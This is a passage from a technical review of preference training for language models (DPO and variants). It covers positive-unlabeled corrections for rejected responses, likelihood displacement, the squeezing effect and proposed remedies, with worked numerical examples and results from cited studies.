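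| Bad responses that are long, with matching weights | 20% | 20% |
| Bad responses that are long, with the weights of Feng and colleagues | 20% | 0.4% |

The last row shows the cost of using the wrong weights. The corresponding loss for data that keep every pair is:

R = ½ · avg_chosen((1 + π) · ℓ₊ − π · ℓ₋) + ½ · avg_rejected((2 − π) · ℓ₋ − (1 − π) · ℓ₊)

At π = 0.7, the subtracted terms have weights of 0.35 and 0.15, half the 0.7 and 0.3 in the version from Feng's group. Tate and colleagues keep every pair but use the original weights, and call the result unbiased. That combination does not recover the true loss when the two classes are perfectly separable.

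Even with the right weights, the estimate for bad responses becomes more sensitive to measurement error as models improve. At π = 0.95, the formula is 10.5 · rejected − 9.5 · chosen, so an error of one percentage point in the measured length of rejected responses changes the estimate by more than ten points. Judge errors increase this sensitivity by making the chosen and rejected sets more alike. If the judge picks the wrong response in a fraction ε of mixed pairs, the gap a − b is 2π(1 − π)(1 − 2ε). At π = 0.7, raising ε from 0 to 0.2 shrinks the gap from 42 points to 25.

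The correction can still make a large difference when its assumptions hold, as they did by design in Feng and colleagues' experiments. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with π = 0.8, a classifier that treated winners as positive and losers as negative classified only 37% of test images correctly. The absolute-value correction raised that to 83%.

Feng and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful examples instead of reweighting them. Their method, based on the earlier RankPruning, keeps only the losers that the model currently scores lowest, up to the number that should be truly negative. At π = 0.7, it keeps 38% of losers and 89% of winners. A version that also used a slowly updated copy of the model as a guide reached 84% on the same CIFAR-10 test. The method relies on the model to score every positive example above every negative one, which is hard early in training.

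Learning from two unlabeled sets has also worked on text. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) used this method to clean up labels that a language model had assigned to patents, protein structures and texts in low-resource languages. The cleaned labels were more accurate than the model's first answers. These were classification tasks with a definite right answer, and the two sets came from the model's guesses rather than from comparisons.

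### Missing findings in chest X-ray reports

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues brought the PU loss into DPO in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (August 2026). Their method, PU-DPO, is for models that write reports from chest X-rays. These models learn from radiologists' past reports, which often leave out minor findings. For example, if a doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the report may not mention an enlarged heart.

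Two radiologists re-examined X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, to measure these omissions. A finding counted as present if either radiologist considered it definite or probable.

| Finding | Missing from the original report, among cases the radiologists saw | Present, among cases the report did not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
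| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The highest omission rate, 43.8%, is based on only 32 cases, and requiring both radiologists to agree would probably have lowered it. The right-hand column is more relevant to rejected responses because it shows what share of unlabeled cases are actually positive. That share is 7–20%, much lower than in preference pairs from a good model, where around half of the rejected responses may be acceptable.

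PU-DPO builds its own pairs. The model writes a report, and a second language model edits it into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that leaves it out. Ordinary DPO would prefer the first version if the radiologist's report mentioned the finding, and the second if it did not. PU-DPO treats the unmentioned cases as unlabeled. If m is the margin in favor of the version with the finding, the PU loss simplifies to:

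avg_all images(−log σ(−m)) − π · avg_labeled images(m)

The first term pushes the model to leave the finding out of every report. The second term pushes the model to include the finding wherever a radiologist mentioned it, and how strongly it pushes depends on how common the finding is.

In the main test of this loss, Kobayashi and colleagues started with confirmed cases of pleural effusion and cardiomegaly and an equal number of confirmed negatives. They deleted the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports at random, so SCAR held by design, and gave PU-DPO the true π of 0.5. As the deletions increased, models trained with ordinary DPO reported fewer of the real findings. Models trained with PU-DPO still reported 76–77% of them when 30% were deleted, without more false alarms.

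Dr. DPO, a general method for handling noisy preferences, also missed many findings at the higher deletion rates. It gives less weight to pairs on which the model's loss is unusually high, assuming that these are mislabeled. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this fails when the model cannot yet distinguish the right order from the wrong one. Dr. DPO also does not use π, which PU-DPO was given.

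The results on real omissions were weaker. On 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labeled by majority vote, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings overall than DPO, but the sample was too small to establish a consistent improvement. For cardiomegaly, it recovered no more than DPO. A statistical test showed that the reported cardiomegaly cases differed from the omitted ones, which violates SCAR. Radiologists are probably more likely to omit mild enlargement than severe, so the reported cases don't represent the omitted ones well. For the other two conditions, the test found no difference between reported and omitted cases.

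Kobayashi and colleagues also varied π. Setting it too low loses some of the benefit, but setting it too high makes the model report findings that are not there, so they recommend erring on the low side.

PU-DPO solves a narrower problem than the one rejected responses pose. A finding is either present or absent, so in every pair exactly one of the two edited reports is right about it. The correction deals with pairs whose order may be wrong in one direction. It doesn't cover pairs in which both answers are right, as when both name Canberra.

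### Other people's writing as unlabeled data

C-BPO, the personalization method that Ma and colleagues published in May 2026, comes closer to protecting good text that training would otherwise make less likely. It uses the target user's past texts as positive examples and treats other users' texts as unlabeled instead of bad, because a clear abstract or an informative headline follows conventions that all users share.

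C-BPO combines the losses of BCO with the non-negative PU correction:

avg_user(ℓ₊) + max(0, avg_others(ℓ₋) − α · avg_user(ℓ₋)) / (1 − α)

Here α replaces π and measures how much the other users' texts overlap with the target user's preferences. Ma and colleagues estimate α before training by applying Elkan and Noto's classifier method to numerical representations of the texts.

The tests of C-BPO covered five writing tasks and used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote, from 0 to 1.

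| Task | Fine-tuning on the user's texts only | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO, which treat the other users' texts as bad, did worse on every task than training that ignored those texts. With the correction, the same texts became useful, and C-BPO beat BCO by 0.026 on average and KTO by 0.035.

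Two further results support the explanation that shared qualities were the problem. The best α was higher when the other users wrote much like the target user than when they wrote very differently. In a group of similar users, BCO sharply lowered the probability of the other users' texts, while C-BPO lowered it less.

However, the PU formula does not strictly apply here, because it requires an unlabeled set that contains positive examples, and none of the other users' texts are by the target user. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and reinterpret the mixture as one of features instead of texts, with α as an "empirical correction coefficient". The experiment shows that subtracting part of the user's own loss helps in practice, but it does not show that doing so recovers the true loss on bad examples.

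Even with the subtraction, training pushes down every text by another user. It compensates by pushing the target user's texts up harder, which helps a good text by another user only to the extent that the model treats it like the target user's texts. In a preference dataset, a short correct answer that lost would get some protection if short correct answers to other questions had won, but a fact that appears only in the losing response would get very little.

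### Where ordinary preference pairs break the assumptions

For rejected responses, SCAR would mean that every acceptable response is equally likely to win. At π = 0.7, with independent responses and a perfect judge, each acceptable response would win 65% of its comparisons and each unaligned one 15%. This large gap would make the two groups easy to separate.

Real judges usually prefer better answers among the acceptable ones too. If they rank responses on a continuous scale, a response that is better than 40% of the others wins 40% of its comparisons. If the worst 30% of responses are unaligned, their win rates range from 0% to 30%, and those of acceptable responses range from 30% to 100%, with no gap between the two groups. The acceptable responses that lose are mostly the weaker ones, just as the omitted cases of cardiomegaly were probably the milder ones.

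This can make the correction worse than none at all. In the length example with every pair kept, if judges always prefer a long acceptable answer to a short acceptable one, the share of long responses becomes 68% among the chosen and 28% among the rejected. Even with the right π and weights, the correction then estimates that −19% of bad responses are long. The true figure is 20%, so treating rejected responses as bad, which gives 28%, comes much closer. The corrected estimate exaggerates how strongly shortness indicates a bad answer, which would count against the short answer "Canberra".

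Differences between prompts cause a separate error. Suppose π is 0.95 on half of the prompts and 0.45 on the other half, and judges choose at random between acceptable answers. A developer who uses the correct average, 0.7, would estimate that 28% of bad responses are long, when the true share is 20%. Measuring the acceptable shares of chosen and rejected responses directly, instead of calculating them from π, would fix the error in this example.

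It would not fix the underlying mismatch. In the same example, 82% of the acceptable rejected responses answer easy prompts, compared with 59% of the acceptable chosen ones. If good answers to easy prompts are shorter or simpler than good answers to hard ones, the chosen responses again don't represent the acceptable rejected ones well. Kobayashi and colleagues reduce a similar problem by treating each finding, location and severity as a separate PU problem with its own π. A chat dataset often has only one pair per prompt, too few to estimate anything for that prompt alone. Grouping prompts by subject or difficulty might help, but each group would need its own labeled sample.

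### The nearest tests on chat data

No published study appears to apply a PU correction to responses that lost comparisons in general chat data. Some methods apply the idea to preference data, but they treat verdicts or whole pairs as unlabeled instead of losing responses. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026), the positive examples are an AI judge's verdicts that a human confirmed, and the unlabeled ones are verdicts that no human checked. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* treats a pair of images as unlabeled when each is better in a different way, such as when one is more beautiful and the other more accurate. Both methods address whether the recorded order is right, but not whether the loser was good enough.

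The closest work is *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains reward models on users' actions, such as copying a response. A copied response is probably good, but people also leave good responses uncopied, especially in casual conversation. In their experiments, the researchers converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into good and bad labels and simulated users who copied only some of the good responses.

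The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label. ImplicitRM is the researchers' own method, which also estimates how likely each response is to prompt a user to act.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied responses counted as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
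| PU loss | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| PU loss with the non-negative correction | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The PU loss helped on all three datasets even though the simulation violated SCAR, and modeling the violation helped further. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the ImplicitRM reward also resisted harmful requests better, scoring 0.93 on HarmBench compared with 0.84 when uncopied responses were counted as bad.

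Lost comparisons are harder than the simulated case in two ways. Every copied response in the simulation was good, but when both responses in a comparison are bad, the winner is bad too. Whether a response wins also depends on the response it is compared with, as well as on its own qualities.

ImplicitRM also has an ambiguity that more data would not remove. If users copy a certain kind of response 30% of the time, it may be good 30% of the time and always copied when good, or good 60% of the time and copied half the time when good. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct. Comparisons have a corresponding ambiguity, since a response may lose often because it is bad or because its rivals are excellent.

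Another approach avoids hard labels for the doubtful responses. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, train a small student model with one answer per prompt from a stronger teacher. They treat the teacher's answer as positive and the student's own answers as unlabeled, because some of the student's answers may be correct in a different way. The student scores each of its answers against the teacher's, and training shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones in proportion to a soft weight. The method uses the PU view of the data without the PU loss, since it has no π and subtracts nothing.

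Kou and colleagues compared soft weighting with the common shortcut of marking the teacher's answer as chosen and the student's as rejected. Before this stage of training, an AI judge preferred a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's answers to GPT-4o's on 61% of geometry problems. From that starting point, DPO with the shortcut lowered the rate to 46%, while soft weighting raised it to 72%. The soft method also used several student answers per prompt instead of one, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the shortcut marking correct answers as rejected.

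## What lowering the probability of a rejected response does to other responses

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so when training lowers one, others must rise. Making an acceptable response less likely does little harm if the probability moves to equally good responses, but more if it moves to worse ones.

### Three responses with independent scores

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. A is the chosen response, B is acceptable but lost to A, and C is bad. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model computes a score for each response, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the response's score. Assume for now that training can change each score independently.

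The gradient of log p(B) is 1 − p(B) for B's own score and −p for the score of any other response with probability p. A gradient step of size 1 that only lowers log p(B) therefore changes the scores as follows:

A: +0.5

B: −(1 − 0.3) = −0.7

C: +0.2

The more likely response gains more probability. The new probabilities are 0.68 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.20 for C, so A gained almost all of the probability that B lost.

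If the model had favored the bad response instead, with C at 0.5 and A at 0.2, the same step would raise C to 0.68 and leave A at 0.20. The chance of an acceptable response would fall from 50% to 32%.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that when a single training step lowers the probability of a next token (a word or part of a word), the remaining probability concentrates on a few alternatives, and a larger step concentrates it more. The alternatives keep the same relative shares only if they were all equally likely at the start.

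DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. When the chosen response A and the rejected response B are alternatives at the same point, raising A and lowering B have opposite effects on the score of any other response C, and these effects cancel. A's score rises by 1, B's falls by 1, and C's doesn't change.

| Starting probabilities of A, B and C | After lowering B only | After raising A and lowering B |
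|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.68, 0.12, 0.20 | 0.81, 0.07, 0.12 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.20, 0.12, 0.68 | 0.47, 0.10, 0.43 |

With both pushes, the bad response becomes less likely from either starting point. The chosen response cannot lose probability in this simple example, because no other score rises as much as its own. But chosen responses often become less likely during real DPO training. In real models, unlike in this example, different responses share parameters and each response has many tokens.

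### Shared features and likelihood displacement

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each possible next token has its own list, the unembedding W. The token's score is the dot product of the two lists, so changing the hidden embedding changes the scores of all tokens.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, work out what this means for a pair of one-token responses. Training moves the hidden embedding toward the chosen token and away from the rejected one, so the score of any other token z changes in proportion to:

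W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

The subtraction removes what the two responses have in common. An invented example shows why this matters when both responses in a pair are good. In the example, each of three whole responses to a harmful request counts as a single token with two features. The first feature is 1 for refusing and −1 for complying, and the second measures detail.

- Refusal with an explanation: (1, 1), probability 0.50
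- Curt refusal: (1, 0), probability 0.25
- Detailed harmful answer: (−1, 2), probability 0.25

If the explained refusal beats the curt one, the difference between them is (0, 1), because both refuse and they differ only in detail. A step of size 1 adds 1 to the score of the explained refusal, 0 to the curt one and 2 to the harmful answer. Their probabilities become 0.39, 0.07 and 0.53. The step widens the margin between the two refusals, as DPO is designed to do, but it lowers the chance of refusing from 75% to 47%.

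The probability of the chosen refusal fell from 0.50 to 0.39, a drop known as likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Suppose instead that the explained refusal had beaten the harmful answer, which makes a mixed pair. The difference is (2, −1), and refusing counts heavily. After one step, the chosen refusal has probability 0.42, the curt refusal has 0.58, and the harmful answer is near zero. The chosen response has again lost probability, but this displacement is benign because the probability went to another refusal.

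### Training on a single pair of words

Razin and colleagues tested how little it takes to cause displacement. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first trained three models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

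| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
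| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" without a capital letter. When they had similar meanings, it often went to a word with the opposite meaning. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so the difference between them contains little of that shared meaning.

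Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, conflicts between training examples or the imitation training that precedes DPO. This experiment used only one prompt and one token per response. The results were similar when the researchers skipped the imitation training and when they replaced DPO with IPO (identity preference optimization), a variant that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

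### Scoring the similarity of two responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings along the chosen response and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then:

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A high score means that the model represents the rejected and chosen responses similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement in that case. The formula simplifies the theory by setting certain coefficients to 1. Most of these coefficients were positive in the models tested.

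To check the prediction, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking. They trained three models on each group separately. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

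CHES also depends on the lengths of the two responses. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a chosen response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. Real embeddings differ, but in Llama-3-8B over 99% of their dot products on UltraFeedback were positive, so longer rejected responses tend to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by the lengths when they used the score to filter data.

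### Pairs of refusals

The strongest evidence that pairs in which both responses are good can do harm comes from the same paper. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals beat non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the winner.

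DPO on these pairs had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. If refusing is the standard, both responses in these pairs were good, so most of the negative examples were acceptable. If the model had refused every prompt with the same probability of 74.4%, two independent samples would both be refusals for about 55% of prompts. The higher figure suggests that the model nearly always refused some prompts and rarely refused others.

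Wrong labels cannot explain the result. The judge never preferred a non-refusal to a refusal, and breaking the ties at random instead of with a reward model gave similar results. The losses designed to be robust to flipped labels would therefore have had little to correct.

The researchers then trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Each set lowered the refusal rate about as much as the full dataset did. Training on two non-refusals directly favors a harmful response, but training on two refusals also made refusals less common, even though it favors a refusal.

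Same-type pairs tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than mixed ones. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. The filtered set was much smaller, but less training alone would only have reduced the drop, not caused a rise. DPO on a separate set of responses, written by a range of models and labeled by people, also avoided the drop.

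Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are universal, and they note that DPO has improved many models in general use. In this experiment, the data had one purpose and the alternative to refusing was harmful. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, by contrast, the likely alternatives to one correct answer are mostly other ways of saying "Canberra".

### Rejected responses that were already unlikely

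Two real responses often differ within the first few words. After that, the push up on the preferred response and the push down on the rejected one act on choices that follow different text, so their side effects no longer cancel. At some points in the rejected response, almost nothing offsets the push down.

Suppose that at such a point the model gives the rejected token a probability of 1%, a sensible alternative 10% and its favorite token 89%. If the tokens' scores are independent, one step of size 1 against the rejected token changes these probabilities to 0.2%, 4.8% and 95%. The sensible alternative loses about five percentage points, although the rejected token loses less than one.

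*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It happens because softmax makes probabilities add up to 1. If the rejected token's probability is already negligible, it can hardly fall further, but the same training step raises the most likely token's score a lot, and normalization then shrinks the probabilities of all the other tokens. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is less likely and when one token is already much more likely than the rest.

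The researchers who named the effect tested it on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen response, the rejected response and rephrasings of both became less likely. Rephrasings of the rejected response fell faster than those of the chosen one, although the training data included none of the rephrasings. So if a rejected response is acceptable, other wordings of the same answer can also become less likely.

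The missing probability went to the tokens that were already most likely. At each position in the chosen response, the researchers recorded the token with the highest probability at that point in training. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A sequence of the most likely tokens is not necessarily a good response, and the researchers suggest that this shift is one reason some models start repeating phrases.

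Their remedy was to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO pushed them down. They first trained the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, arguing that both are often reasonably good, and then ran DPO as usual. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had preferred the answers of the model trained on both kinds of response only 47% of the time.

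Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it lowers the probability of unsuccessful attempts. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in models trained this way and links it to limited exploration, since a model that concentrates probability on its most likely continuation is less likely to find a different solution.

### Does the rejected response dominate the gradient?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give another explanation for why both responses fall. Measured with respect to the two probabilities themselves, the sizes of DPO's gradients have this ratio:

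gradient for the rejected response / gradient for the chosen response = p(y_w) / p(y_l)

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.01, the gradient for the rejected response is 40 times as large. The imbalance grows as training widens the gap. Yan and colleagues describe three results, the "3D" in their paper's title: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) derives a ratio of the same form.

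The ratio of probabilities exaggerates the imbalance because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities themselves. DPO's gradient formula gives equal weight to the two responses' log-probabilities. Some imbalance remains when the responses have diverged. A token's log-probability changes by 1 − p per unit change in its own score, where p is the token's probability. The push on a rejected token with a probability of 0.01 is therefore 0.99, about ten times the push of 0.1 on a chosen token with a probability of 0.9, while the ratio of their probabilities is 90. *3D-Properties* (2024), the earlier version, also finds in an appendix that the gradients for single tokens are on the same scale.

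Yan and colleagues demonstrated the three properties with a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two unseen responses became more likely. The damage was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses were both fairly likely at the start, as they would be if the model had written them itself.

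*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of DPO that raises the probability of chosen responses from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones, and found less evidence that the second part dominates. On data similar to the training set, the first part accounted for most of DPO's effect, and the second had no clear influence. On unfamiliar data, lowering the probability of rejected responses did affect the model's behavior, but only later in training. If this holds generally, tests on prompts like those in the training set could miss damage that appears on other prompts.

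The explanations so far support conflicting choices of training data. Sampling both responses from the model being trained reduces squeezing, because the rejected response is then not very unlikely. But if the model is good, many pairs will contain two similar, acceptable responses, as happened in the refusal experiment. Similarity explains that result better than squeezing does, because the model had written the rejected refusals itself.

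### When displacement is harmless or useful

A fall in the probability of one exact wording can mean little, because a long answer can be worded in many equivalent ways. A model can give a correct answer more often even while each recorded wording of it becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

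Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether it helps to keep chosen responses likely. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a third method. A reward model compared their answers to 433 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. Models that assigned chosen responses a higher probability did not reliably give better answers. A curve fitted the relationship with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Wider gaps in probability between chosen and rejected responses did not reliably help either, and very wide gaps made the DPO and IPO models worse after about 1,000 training steps.

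Models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability were better at factual recall, but a slightly lower probability made answers more diverse and improved performance on new prompts. Some loss of probability for an acceptable response may therefore be part of a useful change.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the fall has gone too far. Both concern the ten most likely next tokens:

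- The probabilities of these ten tokens become less even after first becoming more even. This suggests that other tokens have overtaken those in the chosen response.
- The ten tokens together lose probability. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer.

The first sign resembles squeezing and the second resembles the dispersal that Yan and colleagues describe, so both can happen. Neither sign shows whether the responses that gained probability are acceptable. To find out, a developer has to sample responses before and after training and check them against the standard, as in the refusal experiment.

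### Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response

The most common remedy adds a second term to the loss, −λ log p(y_w), which rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. Shi and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron models used such a term. With this term, the loss distinguishes between outcomes that have the same margin. In the earlier DPO example, a chosen response that rose by 2 and one that fell by 1 could both have a loss of 0.474. With λ = 0.1, the new term makes the loss 0.3 higher for the second outcome than for the first.

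In the example with two refusals, adding a term that raises the winning response's likelihood as strongly as DPO's own push would raise the explained refusal from 50% to 59%, instead of lowering it to 39%. Refusals overall would still fall from 75% to 70%, because the curt refusal keeps losing probability and the harmful answer still gains some from being detailed. The added term keeps the winning response from losing probability, but it helps other acceptable responses only as far as they share features with that response.

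In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised the refusal rate more. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows a related tradeoff. Its method lets a developer choose how far to raise the probability of chosen responses, but raising it further shrinks the margin between chosen and rejected responses.

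*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compared its own method, MixDPO, with two versions of the remedy on Llama-3-8B, trained on UltraFeedback. One version was the plain likelihood term, and the other was DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely. Both did worse than MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs in the data but trains on them differently. This is evidence against discarding every close pair.

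*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) combined a likelihood term with a length-adjusted version of DPO, and the decline in the probability of chosen responses largely disappeared. However, the experiment had no comparison without the term, so it does not show how much of this effect was due to the term.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Other remedies limit how much the loss rewards making the rejected response less likely. In the DPO loss, the rejected response contributes −β log(p(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)) to the margin. This term grows without limit as the response becomes less likely, so a model can keep lowering the loss by suppressing the rejected response alone. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bounded-DPO, which limits this contribution. If the limit were 0.5, for example, the chosen response would have to become likely enough to contribute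 the other 0.5 of a margin of 1. Cho and colleagues report that their method balances raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's better than existing methods do.

IPO aims to limit the whole margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which is different from limiting the rejected response's contribution to it. A model can reach a target margin while the probabilities of both responses fall, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well as DPO.

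*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the updates that lower a rejected response's probability only after that response has become very unlikely. The paper argues that these updates are useful at first, but that later ones teach the model little and also lower the probability of other responses. The method protects those other responses better than the rejected one, because a rejected but acceptable response with a probability of 0.3 would still get full-strength updates until it was rare.

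In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly the model associates each of the two responses with the prompt, and reduce the weight of the more strongly associated one. This improved Qwen-2-7B-Instruct by 8.01% over the baseline methods on the safety test StrongReject. When they split their training data in half by how unequal these associations were, the more unequal half produced larger margins but less safe models.

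Unequal weights also make the margin change when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. Suppose the chosen response has a weight of 4/3, the rejected one has a weight of 2/3, and both log-probabilities fall by 3. With β = 0.1, the margin shrinks by 0.2, so training discourages the fall. If the weights are swapped, the margin grows by 0.2, so training encourages it. The method could therefore worsen displacement on pairs where the rejected response gets the larger weight.

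Zhao and colleagues used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and say that safety pairs typically contain one safe response and one unsafe one. In the audit by Kumar and colleagues, only about 16% of the pairs in that dataset were of that kind. Some of the improvement may therefore come from gentler treatment of pairs in which both responses failed, but the experiment does not separate the types of pair.

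*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids applying the DPO loss to ambiguous pairs. Its method tries small changes to the model's parameters and counts a change as favorable if it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A change that made both responses less likely would fail this test, even if it widened the margin between them. The method still favors making the rejected response less likely, whether or not that response was acceptable.

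### Anchoring everything else

A penalty for moving away from the reference model can control where the removed probability goes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derived such a penalty for training on negative examples alone. Writing k for its strength, training maximizes:

−(average of log p(y) over rejected responses) − k · KL(p_ref, p)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, giving the most weight to responses that are likely under the reference model. In the example with three independent responses, where B is the only negative example, setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best model gives A and C probabilities proportional to k · p_ref, and B a probability proportional to k · p_ref − 1.

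With k = 5, starting probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C become 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. B ends up about where the single negative step left it, but A and C now share the probability it lost in proportion to their starting probabilities, so A remains 2.5 times as likely as C. When A starts at 0.2 and C at 0.5, A, the chosen response, rises to 0.25, compared with 0.20 after the negative step alone.

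If the penalty is too weak, with k below 1/0.3 (about 3.3), the objective has no maximum, and training can keep improving it by driving B toward zero. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive a stronger penalty for prompts with few negative examples, but for simplicity they use one strength for all prompts.

An anchor also provides no way to identify an acceptable response among the negative examples. In the second case, the chance of an acceptable response still falls from 50% to 37.5%, because B was acceptable and most of B's probability moves to the bad response.

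Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from the fact that the DPO loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall by the same amount. They show that the full loss, averaged over all possible responses, contains a term that would prevent this shared fall, but that the term no longer prevents it when the loss is computed only from labeled pairs. Their method, PRO, restores the term by treating all unlabeled responses as one large "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses, so computing it takes almost no extra work.

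At PRO's optimum, the total probability of the unlabeled responses changes by a fixed factor relative to the reference model, but PRO does not control how that total is divided among them. Labeled responses that won more often than they lost have a higher factor than the unlabeled group, those that lost more often have a lower one, and those with equal wins and losses have the same one. This would protect an acceptable response that wins half of its comparisons, but not one that appears in the data only once, as a loser.

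### Choosing rejected responses far from the chosen one

Published tests of these remedies still use fairly small, older models. The 2026 experiments used Qwen-2-7B and Mistral-7B for Balanced DPO, and Llama-3-8B for MixDPO. *Suan*, a September 2026 paper on safety training, describes displacement as a structural result of how DPO and similar methods compute their gradients, so newer models trained with these losses could still show displacement.

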